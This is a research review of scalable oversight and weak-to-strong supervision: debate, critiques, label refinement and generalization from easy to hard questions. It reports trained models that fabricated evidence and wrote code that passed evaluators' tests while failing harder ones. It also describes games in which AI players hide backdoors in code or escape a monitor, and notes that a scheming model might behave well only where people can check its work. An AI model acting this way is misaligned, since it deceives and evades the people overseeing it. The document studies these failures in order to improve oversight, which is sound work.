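The first model answered reading questions and argued for its answers. Its reward came from a reward model, which was trained to predict human judgment using either people's verdicts on such arguments or general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The second model wrote programs. Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. They chose these because people in a pilot study typically wrote two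 or three simple tests for each program.

New evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. The false acceptance rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

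| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

The models became barely more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. With the first kind of reward, evaluators of the reading answers did worse than they would have by guessing. The trained reading model selected or fabricated evidence and gave consistent arguments for false conclusions. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests but failed more complex ones.

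The programming result is less surprising than the others, since the reward left out complex tests by design. The short time limits probably also raised the error rates. But the reward from Chatbot Arena resembles what companies use, and it had a similar effect. The evaluators had no AI help, so the study shows the kind of answers a critic would have to expose but doesn't test whether a critic could expose them. The closest evidence is the DeepMind experiment with Gemini, where a trained critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer, but the judge was a model.

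### An opposing critic

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation may defer to the AI. One remedy is to show the rater the case against the explanation as well. The debates between people support this remedy, and so does the finding that, when GPT-3.5 was wrong, participants who read both arguments were more accurate.

Oversight methods have a harder time beating an AI that picks its own answer and is usually right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any method had done so with human judges and a modern frontier model. Part of the difficulty is that such an AI leaves few errors to catch. Suppose an opposing case makes people 15 points more accurate when the AI is wrong and 2 points less accurate when it is right. Overall accuracy then rises by about 2 points if the AI is wrong on 25% of questions,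 but falls by about 1 point if it is wrong on 5%. The opposing case might still be useful in reinforcement learning, where a student model can learn to repeat any error that the labeler accepts.

An opposing critic can also invent flaws, and then the labeler needs a critique of the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes adding further levels of critique, on the hypothesis that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique is easier still. It reports support for this from experiments with people, AI models, and both together. However, the labeler still has to turn a verdict on the last critique into a label for the original answer, and a program may not work even if one objection to it is mistaken.

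### Evidence without a verdict

Another remedy is to show labelers the evidence an AI has found without its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. Raters marked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses as accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for people when several voted on each sentence.

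The AI rater's confidence was the share of its repeated attempts that agreed on a verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore gave these sentences to people and kept the AI's label for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then gave the human raters different kinds of AI help. When raters saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only search results and selected quotations, the help improved their ratings where the AI was right and didn't worsen them where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that the assisted raters were right on about 85% of the difficult sentences.

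In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, by contrast, online research did not make people more accurate than GPT-4. Those participants had read GPT-4's argument first, which may have influenced what they looked for. Jain and colleagues also asked people for help only where the AI was unsure, so people had more to correct.

As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and help that pointed to a verdict made them less accurate. A labeling project that runs for months would therefore have to keep checking whether its help still improves accuracy. The study measured the accuracy of the ratings, not the effect of training a model on them.

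Evidence also helps labelers only if they check the right things. Judges in the debate study could trust every quotation, but a dishonest consultant could leave out the relevant passage. The programmers who evaluated code for Wen and colleagues could run any tests they liked, but the trained model's programs often passed the ones they chose.

### A judgment before the help

Labelers can also record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI advice, probably because it made people think about the question first. The studies of debate and confirmation bias add little evidence, because all their participants recorded a first judgment and there was no comparison group that didn't. In the confirmation bias studies, people still moved strongly toward the model's answer. Many had been close to guessing, so they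 had little reason to defend their first choice. Recording a judgment first may work better for labelers who know something about the subject.

Many labeling projects instead ask people to correct labels from an AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked tables of emissions data that an AI had labeled. Those with less favorable attitudes toward AI were more accurate, mainly because they left fewer of its errors uncorrected. Encountering errors in the first three tables did not make annotators noticeably more careful with the next seven. More than half of the annotators did not complete the attitude survey, so the link between attitudes and accuracy is uncertain.

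Whether or not it reduces bias, recording a first judgment also gives researchers an unassisted and an assisted label from the same person for the same question. They could train one student on each set of labels and measure whether the assistance improved the student. The second confirmation bias study collected such pairs for only 48 questions, which is probably too few to train a student.

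## What the student inherits from assisted labels

More accurate labels do not always make a better student. Sang and colleagues tried one boosting method that raised label accuracy by a point but did not consistently help the students. A likely reason is that students copy some errors more readily than others, so it matters which errors the help removes and which it leaves or adds. The evidence on which errors students copy concerns the third link of the chain, from labels to student, and all of it comes from supervisors who had no debate or critique to read. Applying it to assisted labels is therefore an inference.

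### Scattered and systematic errors

A scattered error, such as a tired labeler's slip, is one that nothing about the question predicts. A systematic error follows a pattern, as when a labeler approves every program that passes the sample inputs.

Suppose labels for one kind of yes/no question are right 70% of the time, with scattered errors. A student that treats 11 such questions alike and follows the majority of their labels will learn the right rule 92% of the time, or 98% of the time with 25 questions. If the supervisor gets that kind of question wrong every time, the student will learn the wrong rule however many examples it sees.

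The next table shows an invented case with 1,000 labeled items, in which the student corrects 60% of the scattered errors and 10% of the systematic ones.

| | Unassisted labels | Assisted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 300 | 50 |
| Systematic errors | 0 | 150 |
| Label accuracy | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Errors the student keeps | 120 | 20 + 135 = 155 |
| Student accuracy | 88.0% | 84.5% |

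The assistance removed a third of the label errors but made the student trained on those labels worse. At these correction rates, with 200 errors left in the assisted labels, the student improves only if fewer than 80 of those errors are systematic.

Help can make labelers' errors systematic if they respond to it in the same way each time. For example, labelers who all trust a model that overlooks a legal exception will make the same mistake, whereas if they had guessed, their mistakes would have varied from question to question. McAleese and colleagues warned of such biases when they proposed critics for code. The experiments that trained students on assisted labels did not separate the remaining errors into scattered and systematic ones, so they can't show how often this happens.

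### A supervisor's value to a particular student

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the theory for a simple, linear student. Linear means that training on a half-and-half mixture of two sets of labels gives the average of the students trained on each set separately. They judge a supervisor by the mean squared error of the student trained on its labels, not that of the supervisor itself.

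In the main case, the student learns the function that best fits the labels, out of those it can represent. Suppose a student predicts house prices from floor area with a straight line. If the supervisor's valuations are too high for some houses and too low for others, regardless of size, the errors cancel out. If the supervisor overvalues large houses, the line becomes too steep. If the supervisor undervalues houses with red doors, the student can't learn that pattern because its only input is floor area. Whether an error is systematic for this purpose therefore depends on what the student can learn.

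Li and Cai split the supervisor's error into a transmitted part, which the student can represent, and a filtered part, which it can't:

supervisor's error = transmitted error + filtered error

student's error = A + transmitted error

Here A is the error the student would have after training on correct labels. The student beats its supervisor exactly when the supervisor error it filters out is larger than A. In one of the paper's examples, supervisors with the same average error of 5 lead to a student error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. These figures would arise if A were 2 and the supervisor's error consisted of parts of size 4 and 1. The student's error would then be 2 + 1 = 3 if it filtered out the large part and 2 + 4 = 6 if it filtered out the small part.

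A more capable student can represent more patterns, which lowers A but also leaves less to filter out. A student that could represent every pattern would reproduce its supervisor's labels exactly. Burns and colleagues had the same worry about future models that are very good at predicting human errors.

The theory also covers linear students that learn some patterns more readily than others. Such a student can do better with wrong labels than with correct ones. For example, if a student predicts half the value of each label and the right answer is 1, a correct label leads it to predict 0.5, while a wrong label of 2 leads it to predict 1. A student can therefore exceed the strong ceiling used to calculate PGR.

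Li and Cai prove that, in this setting, choosing supervisors by their own accuracy can make the student's error above A any number of times larger than the best achievable, although the absolute loss stays bounded. More unlabeled questions don't solve the problem. In one example, two supervisors have errors of 3.25 and 11.25, and students trained on their labels have errors of 4.25 and 8.25. A second possible set of correct answers swaps these figures between the supervisors without changing any label or student prediction, so telling the two cases apart requires some correct answers. The best mixture for the student gives the less accurate supervisor a weight of three-eighths, because its errors partly cancel the other's, and lowers the student's error to 2.

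Disagreements between supervisors reveal where their errors differ, but an error they all make causes no disagreement. This suggests a limit to the debate ensemble, because averaging can't remove a mistake that every debate encourages.

A developer can choose between sources of labels using a few correct answers. With *m* sources and *n* correct answers, the expected loss from weighting the sources imperfectly is at most proportional to (*m* − 1)/*n*, however complex the student is. A developer comparing assisted with unassisted labels has only two sources, so it may be enough to train a student on each and test both on a modest set of carefully checked answers.

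All of the paper's experiments use synthetic data, and they mostly confirm that the formulas hold. In one experiment, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions, but only 0.34 when the errors had structure. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors behave like this. Their theorems apply only approximately to fine-tuning a whole language model, because such training is not linear.

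### Supervisors and students that make the same mistakes

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) expected a student to learn more from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own, and they tested this on real language models.

Measuring this takes some care, because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

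similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its stated probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 is the maximum. On two-option questions, if each model assigns the correct option an average probability of 0.8, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An observed agreement of 0.84 then gives a similarity of (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

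Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion. Each of the 12 pairs went through weak-to-strong training with the confidence term on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. Before this training, Goel and colleagues measured the similarity between each supervisor and its student.

Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The accuracy gap between them explains much of this, because when the supervisor is far more accurate than the untrained student, the two differ more and the student has more to gain. After controlling for this gap, the correlation was −0.35, which was still statistically significant but explains only about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. Nobody varied similarity while holding the supervisor's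 accuracy fixed, so the result doesn't show that dissimilarity causes larger gains.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Supervisor or student trained on correct labels is right | 89.2% |

The last row counts a question as solved if either the supervisor or the student trained on correct labels gets it right. This score is higher than the usual strong ceiling because supervisors knew some answers that a student did not learn even from correct labels. The student trained on weak labels correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that only the supervisor got right, compared with 71.9% of those that only the student trained on correct labels got right. Goel and colleagues attribute the 42.2% to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some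 of it may be chance, since two students trained on the same correct labels would also disagree on some questions.

These results are relevant to experiments in which the student's own model wrote the notes or debates. Such help can give the supervisor knowledge it lacks, but it can also lead the supervisor to make the same mistakes as the student. If the supervisor always copied its helper, the labels would be the student's own answers, mistakes included. The student might still learn more clearly what the task is, but it could not learn any new facts from the labels. By this reasoning, the errors left in the labels would be especially hard for the student to correct, because it already makes them.

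This is an inference, and one result suggests that the benefit can outweigh the harm. In Sang and colleagues' experiment, background notes written by a copy of the student's model raised the student's accuracy by 2.2 points. A direct test would measure how similar the supervisor is to the student with and without help.

A judge's similarity to the student may also matter when its verdicts serve as rewards. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-form answers from other models and found that every judge favored models similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored 10 points higher on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The judge and the student in the Google DeepMind experiment were both Gemini models, so the judge may have been lenient toward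 the errors the student tended to make. Using another developer's model as the judge would only partly help, because Goel and colleagues also found, among 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even across developers.

### Repairing the labels with the student's help

One way to limit inherited error is to let the supervisor reconsider its labels after seeing what a student trained on them produces. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, did this with written solutions, or demonstrations, as labels. Developers usually train a model on demonstrations and then train it further on comparisons between its responses. Ye and colleagues instead used comparisons to repair the demonstrations. Each round has four steps.

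1. They split the demonstrations in half and train a copy of the student on each half.
2. Each copy writes new responses to the prompts in the half it has not seen. On prompts from its own half, it might simply repeat the mistakes it trained on.
3. The supervisor compares the old response to each prompt with the new one. If it prefers the new one, this replaces the old one, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round.
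4. A fresh copy of the student trains on the revised dataset.

The next table compares this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training a model on comparisons. The task was grade-school mathematics. Gemma 2B gave both the demonstrations and the comparisons, and Mistral 7B was the student. The figures are the student's accuracy in percent.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
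|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| cDPO, adapted to random errors | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| rDPO, adapted to random errors | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Refinement also did better than DPO with a 70-billion-parameter student in mathematics and in two other tasks, writing database queries and following instructions safely. Ye and colleagues explain that DPO needs a strong penalty to keep the model from exploiting mistakes in the comparisons, but that penalty also stops it from unlearning mistakes in the demonstrations. Refinement avoids this conflict because each student starts afresh.

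The two adapted versions of DPO are designed to tolerate random errors in the comparisons, but neither performed better at the end of training than at the start. Ye and colleagues suggest that the supervisor's errors were systematic, so methods designed for random noise could do little to correct for them. This is plausible, but the demonstrations were also unreliable, and that alone might explain the lack of improvement.

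According to Ye and colleagues, the dataset improves as long as the supervisor picks the better response more than half the time. This threshold is exact only if the old and new responses are equally likely to be better. Suppose exactly one of the two responses is correct, and it is the old one in 60% of cases. If the supervisor chooses correctly less than 60% of the time, the replacements make the dataset worse.

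The supervisor needs to compare its demonstrations with the student's responses before any are replaced. When Ye and colleagues made the replacements without this step, performance fell on every task. They suggest that models get worse when they train on their own unfiltered output. The replacements may have removed some of the supervisor's scattered mistakes but added patterns of mistakes that the student was already prone to.

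Ye and colleagues also tested the method with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 responses and up to a minute to make each comparison. One participant described a "random forest," a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps. A participant who later compared this answer with the model's correct explanation chose the model's. Over two rounds, refinement improved the student more than DPO did. People accepted fewer of the model's responses in the second round, so the benefit may shrink with more rounds.

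Refinement should work best on scattered errors. If the supervisor makes the same mistake throughout the dataset, both copies of the student can learn it from their own halves and repeat it in their new responses, and the same supervisor then judges those responses. A critique or debate could help by giving the supervisor a reason to doubt its old answer. When Ye and colleagues used reliable comparisons, the accuracy of the revised labels approached or exceeded that of a student trained on correct answers. They mention combining refinement with methods that help people evaluate responses, but did not test the combination.

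### Using weak labels only where the student needs them

Lang and colleagues' selective method avoids some of the supervisor's errors by not using its labels on questions that a classifier predicts the student will answer correctly. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, much of the gain came from the classifier's training task.

Lang and colleagues also tried GPT-2, a much weaker supervisor, again with Qwen-14B as the student. The table gives accuracy in percent.

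| Task | Weak supervisor | Plain training | With confidence term | Selective training | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |

On BoolQ, the confidence term left the student less accurate than its supervisor. The selective method, which relies on the student's own answers only for some questions, still gave a small improvement, but the student closed only 15% of the gap.

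The method adjusts the weak labels it keeps as follows:

new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of other labels

The weights are larger for questions that the student represents similarly. Suppose the supervisor puts the chance that an answer is correct at 0.45, while the average for similar questions is 0.98. The new label is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.503, just above 0.5, so the verdict changes to correct. With the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, this adjustment without the classifier raised the student's accuracy from 88.1% to 89.9% on SciQ and from 80.9% to 82.3% on BoolQ, but had no effect on CosmosQA. The adjustment can only correct errors that similar questions don't share, so it would do little against systematic errors.

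The classifier, which learned from correct answers to other science questions, is the weak point, because if it is wrong about what the student knows, training reinforces the student's mistakes. Lang and colleagues tested how often it ranked a question the student could answer above one the student couldn't. Guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 89.3% on SciQ and about 80% on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but 47.7% on grade-school mathematics.

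Judging by the selective method, help is probably most useful for labeling questions the student is unsure about, because a debate about a question the student can already answer adds little. Lang and colleagues have not combined the method with their debates.

### Many plain labels or fewer assisted ones

Reading a debate takes time and generating one costs money, so a fixed budget buys fewer assisted labels than plain ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studied a similar choice between cheap weak labels and expensive correct ones. It priced a correct label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10, in an imaginary currency. The weak labels came from a model with half a billion parameters, and the student, Llama-3 8B, trained first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. The table gives the best result for each budget, averaged over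 three language tasks.

| Budget | Student accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best on a small budget, because a handful of correct labels could not teach the student the task. A mixture worked best on mid-sized budgets, and buying only correct labels worked best on large ones. The best mixture spent about half of the money on weak labels at $257, but only about 4% at $1,025. Once the student has learned what it can from weak labels, more of them add little, as one would expect if the remaining errors are systematic. The budgets exclude the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak model.

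Mallen and Belrose also tried choosing which questions should get a correct label. They first trained the student on weak labels, then sent the questions it was least certain about to the expensive labeler. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference close to the margin of error, and it did not help at larger budgets. The expensive labeling also has to wait until the first stage of training finishes.

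Larger students seem to need fewer labels. On a broad set of exam questions, 256 to 1,024 correct labels brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew but were not reliably enough for Llama-3 8B. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with only 10 labels, although other training it had already received may have made this easy. If the pattern holds, money for training a strong student is better spent on a few very good labels than on many poor ones, which favors assisted labels.

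But assisted labels can still contain errors, and the experiment does not show what happens when the expensive labels contain errors too. If assistance mainly removes scattered errors, a developer might get the same benefit by buying more unassisted labels. If it removes systematic errors, buying more unassisted labels would not have the same effect, however many were bought. If it adds systematic errors, finishing training on assisted labels could undo some of what the student got right.

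In Elasky and colleagues' programming experiment, a critique cost about a third as much as a full debate and helped the large Qwen judge about as much. Critiques would therefore be better value unless debates leave fewer systematic errors, which nobody measured in that experiment.

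## Whether the help carries over to harder questions

Supervisors most need help with questions they can't answer reliably, but researchers can only measure the benefit on questions with known answers. An average over those questions may hide what happens on the hardest ones. Suppose 80% of the questions are easy, and debate raises label accuracy from 80% to 90% on these but leaves it at 55% on the rest. Average accuracy rises from 75% to 83%, even though the labels on the hard questions are no better.

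Help that works on ordinary questions may not carry over to harder ones, for several reasons. A debate or critique may stop improving the labels as questions get harder. A supervisor that learned to use the help on easy questions may not use it well on hard ones. And a student trained on assisted labels for easy questions may not be able to solve hard ones. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have trained students on labels assisted by debates or critiques and reported the results by difficulty. The partial evidence comes from studies of judges that read debates but did not supervise a student, and of students and reward models trained on easy questions with unassisted labels.

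### Weaker judges and stronger debaters

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the success of oversight depends on the capabilities of both the overseer and the system it oversees. They had 14 language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping its oversight.

- In Mafia, villagers (the Guards) try to find out which player is secretly eliminating them.
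- In Debate, a judge (the Guard) decides between two debaters who argue for opposite answers over three rounds.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a malfunction in a program that still passes its usual tests, and the Guard reviews the program.
- In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from a company, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model narrates what happens.

To measure general capability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, which are based on the Elo system from chess. They then calculated separate ratings for each model as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game, using the formula

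probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

A Guard with the same game rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

In Debate, more capable models were better judges on three of the four question sets, but capability made little difference on BoolQ. The debaters' ratings hardly changed with capability, probably because extra skill helps honest and dishonest debaters alike. This is encouraging because it suggests that a good judge can cope with stronger debaters. In Backdoor Code, more capable models produced more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no more likely to escape detection.

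Engels and colleagues then estimated how well a chain of models could oversee a much stronger one. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger model, which oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 90% of the time give an overall success rate of 81%. For a general capability gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates with the best number of steps were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rates fell further as the gap widened.

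*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites this result as evidence that debate had the highest success rate of the four. But a judge that guesses is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games, so debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. Each debate question set contributed only 20 questions.

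The experiment varied the models but not the difficulty of the questions. Giving a question to a weaker judge partly resembles giving the original judge a harder question, but a harder question can also be too hard for the debaters. Elasky and colleagues found that critiques helped only when the critic was clearly better than the judge at checking solutions. Suppose the judge is right 60% of the time and the critic 85% on moderately hard questions, but 50% and 55% on very hard ones. The critic could then help much less on the very hard questions. Help may therefore be most useful at intermediate difficulty. The gains on code and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles don't settle this, because they are averages over whole problem sets. Saunders and colleagues also found that stronger models' answers are harder to critique.

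### Evaluators trained on easy problems

Training a supervisor to judge debates, as Lang and colleagues did, requires questions with known correct answers. When nobody can answer the hard questions reliably, the supervisor has to practice on easier ones. But it may already know many of those answers, and could then do well in training without learning to weigh the arguments. Lang and colleagues' supervisors labeled questions from the same datasets they had trained on, so the experiment did not test whether training on easier questions helps with harder ones.

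The closest evidence comes from evaluators that worked without debates or critiques. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun and colleagues trained reward models on competition mathematics problems from difficulty levels 1 to 3, then had them score solutions to problems from all five levels. Some reward models scored the final answer, some scored each step of the reasoning, and some did both.

Another model wrote many solutions to each problem, and each solution counted as a vote for its answer, weighted by the evaluator's score. If six solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, while four give 15 and score 0.6 each, then 15 wins by 2.4 to 1.2. Weighted voting did better than an ordinary majority vote, and its advantage was larger on the hard problems.

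The approach also worked to some extent on programming problems. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on introductory problems only, then used it to choose the best of 16 programs written by the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. The chosen programs passed all tests on 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% when the model wrote one program. On competition problems, the rate rose from 1% to 3%, only two more problems out of 100.

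An evaluator's skill can evidently carry over to harder problems, but the ability to use a debate might not. There is also a limit to how well people can apply what they learned from one debate to another question. Carro and colleagues had people read a debate about one aspect of a topic, then asked them about another. For example, the debate might be about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The later question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should find the later question easier.

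Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% afterwards. Carro and colleagues call this a benefit that transfers across related subtopics, but the difference was far from statistically significant (*p* = 1.0). The two figures also appear to come from different questions, which may have differed in difficulty. The later questions were not chosen to be harder, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that the benefit extends to harder ones.

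### Students trained on easy questions

Hase and colleagues reported the most optimistic early results on whether students trained on easy questions can answer hard ones. On hard test questions, training on easy questions usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that training on hard questions did. They call this share the supervision gap recovered (SGR). If a model scores 50% without training, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training, SGR is 80%.

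The result weakened as the difficulty gap grew. On college-level science and mathematics questions, SGR was 74% when Llama-2-70B's prompt contained ten eighth-grade science examples and 57% when it contained ten third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues think the examples mainly bring out knowledge the model already has, which would explain why such simple ones can help with college questions.

They also tested what happens when hard questions are harder to label, in an experiment where the hard training data had twice the error rate of the easy data. Once the error rates reached 10% for easy data and 20% for hard data, training on easy data gave better results on hard college questions. This suggests that if debate makes labels on hard questions accurate enough, training on them may become better than training on easy questions, even if some labels are still wrong. But the experiment did not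 test labels that were wrong because persuasive arguments had misled the supervisor.

Sun and colleagues also used their evaluators, which were trained on easy problems, to reward a student model for its answers to hard problems. The table shows the accuracy (%) of 7-billion-parameter students for two sources of training solutions.

| Training | PRM800K, levels 1–3 | PRM800K, levels 4–5 | MetaMath, levels 1–3 | MetaMath, levels 4–5 |
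|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy problems | 28.2 | 12.2 | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, with correct answers | 42.0 | 14.1 | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| Then reinforcement learning on all problems, with the evaluator's rewards | 45.4 | 14.9 | 53.8 | 16.0 |

The last two rows show alternative ways of continuing from the first. Most of the improvement was on easy problems. The test had about 260 hard problems, so the students trained with the evaluator solved only about two more of them than the students trained on easy problems alone. Training on all the MetaMath problems with another method, iterative DPO, reduced accuracy on hard problems from 14.9% to 10.7%. The evaluators were good enough to help choose among solutions, but these results are weak evidence that training on their rewards helps a student solve harder problems.

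Later work by Kordi and colleagues also casts doubt on the more optimistic results. They divided each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. The difficulty ratings came from item response theory, a method for analyzing school tests, with language models in place of the pupils:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(model's ability − question's difficulty))

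When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Training on either easy or hard questions did not produce consistent gains across all ten groups.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the papers measure difficulty. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues found that these measures have little relation to what language models find difficult. A set of questions that people find easy may therefore contain many that are hard for a model. This would help human supervisors, because the questions they can label would already cover a range of difficulties for the student. The choice of measure can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because Hase and colleagues also found strong results with a model-based measure of difficulty.

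More recent evidence favors a mixture of difficulties. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), students learned from a teacher's predictions on the students' own answers to mathematics problems. Students that practiced only on grade-school problems, or only on extremely hard ones, generally did worse than those that practiced on a varied set. This suggests that assisted labels for easy questions alone may not be enough, although the teacher in this study was stronger than the students, unlike in weak supervision.

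### How filtering removes hard questions

Developers often keep only the labels a supervisor is confident in. Supervisors tend to be less confident on hard questions, so the remaining labels can be mostly for easy ones. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, measured this effect with mathematics problems, using weak labels without AI help.

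The supervisor answered each problem ten times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave its most common answer. Raising the confidence required to keep a problem made the labels more accurate, but it also reduced the average difficulty of the remaining problems from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. The mix of subjects changed too, with the share of problems about counting and probability falling from 10.79% to 4.31%.

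To recover some of the lost problems, Shi and colleagues trained the student on the confident labels and had it answer the problems the filter had removed. They added the answers it gave consistently to the original training set and trained a fresh copy of the student on the combined set. The next table shows percent accuracy on 5,000 test problems for a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek student with a 7-billion-parameter supervisor. The student's own labels had to meet a 40% confidence requirement.

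| Confidence required of the supervisor | Student after filtering | Student after recovering problems |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19.96 | 20.90 |
| 40% | 17.58 | 19.46 |
| 50% | 16.84 | 20.50 |

The student got worse as the filter became stricter, even though the labels became more accurate. Some filtering still helped. On a smaller test of 500 problems, a student trained with the 30% requirement scored 21.2%, compared with 16.8% for one trained on all the weak labels. A stricter filter also leaves fewer problems to train on, so part of the later decline could come from the smaller training set rather than the loss of hard problems.

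Recovering discarded problems helped most after the strictest filter. But this method replaces the supervisor's judgment with the student's on the questions where the supervisor was unsure. If the student keeps making the same mistake, its answer will pass the confidence check. The check is still useful, because with Llama 3 on grade-school problems, adding the student's answers without the check brought no improvement and sometimes reduced accuracy.

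The same selection problem affects Ansh Radhakrishnan's proposal to train a reward model only on assisted comparisons in which the rater is confident. Suppose half of 1,000 comparisons are hard, and raters are confident about 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. The filter keeps 450 easy comparisons and 100 hard ones, so the hard share falls from 50% to 18%. If critiques make raters confident about half of the hard ones, the hard share after filtering rises to 36%.

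This would help only if the extra confidence is justified. Recchia and colleagues found that people can become more confident in an AI's answer even when it is wrong. A filter would then keep those errors. Developers could instead use debates or critiques on the questions that a first filter removes, and check a sample of the results at each level of difficulty. That would keep hard questions in the training data without relying on the student to label them. Shi and colleagues did not test this.

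### Training in difficult fields where people can check answers

Radhakrishnan suggests avoiding much of the gap in difficulty by training models in hard fields where people can still judge the results. He argues that these fields aren't necessarily easier than the ones people struggle to evaluate. For example, designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as hard as AI alignment research, but people may be better at evaluating the protocols because they have spent more time on cryptography. Developers could train a model with reliable supervision in cryptography and hope that what it learns transfers to alignment research.

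This requires generalizing from one field to another instead of from easier questions to harder ones. Radhakrishnan expects that to be easier, at least between related parts of computer science. He is less optimistic about transfer from cryptography to population ethics, though he says he isn't very familiar with cryptography. He also expects developers to eventually need models that generalize to harder problems, but perhaps only after AI has helped with much of the safety research.

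The help may not carry over to harder questions if people can check answers in a field because it has clear standards, such as whether an attack breaks a protocol. Alignment research may lack an equally clear test, and a student that learned to satisfy one kind of test would not necessarily perform well without it. A model may also be able to distinguish the fields people can check, and Radhakrishnan warns that a scheming model could behave well in those fields and cause problems elsewhere.

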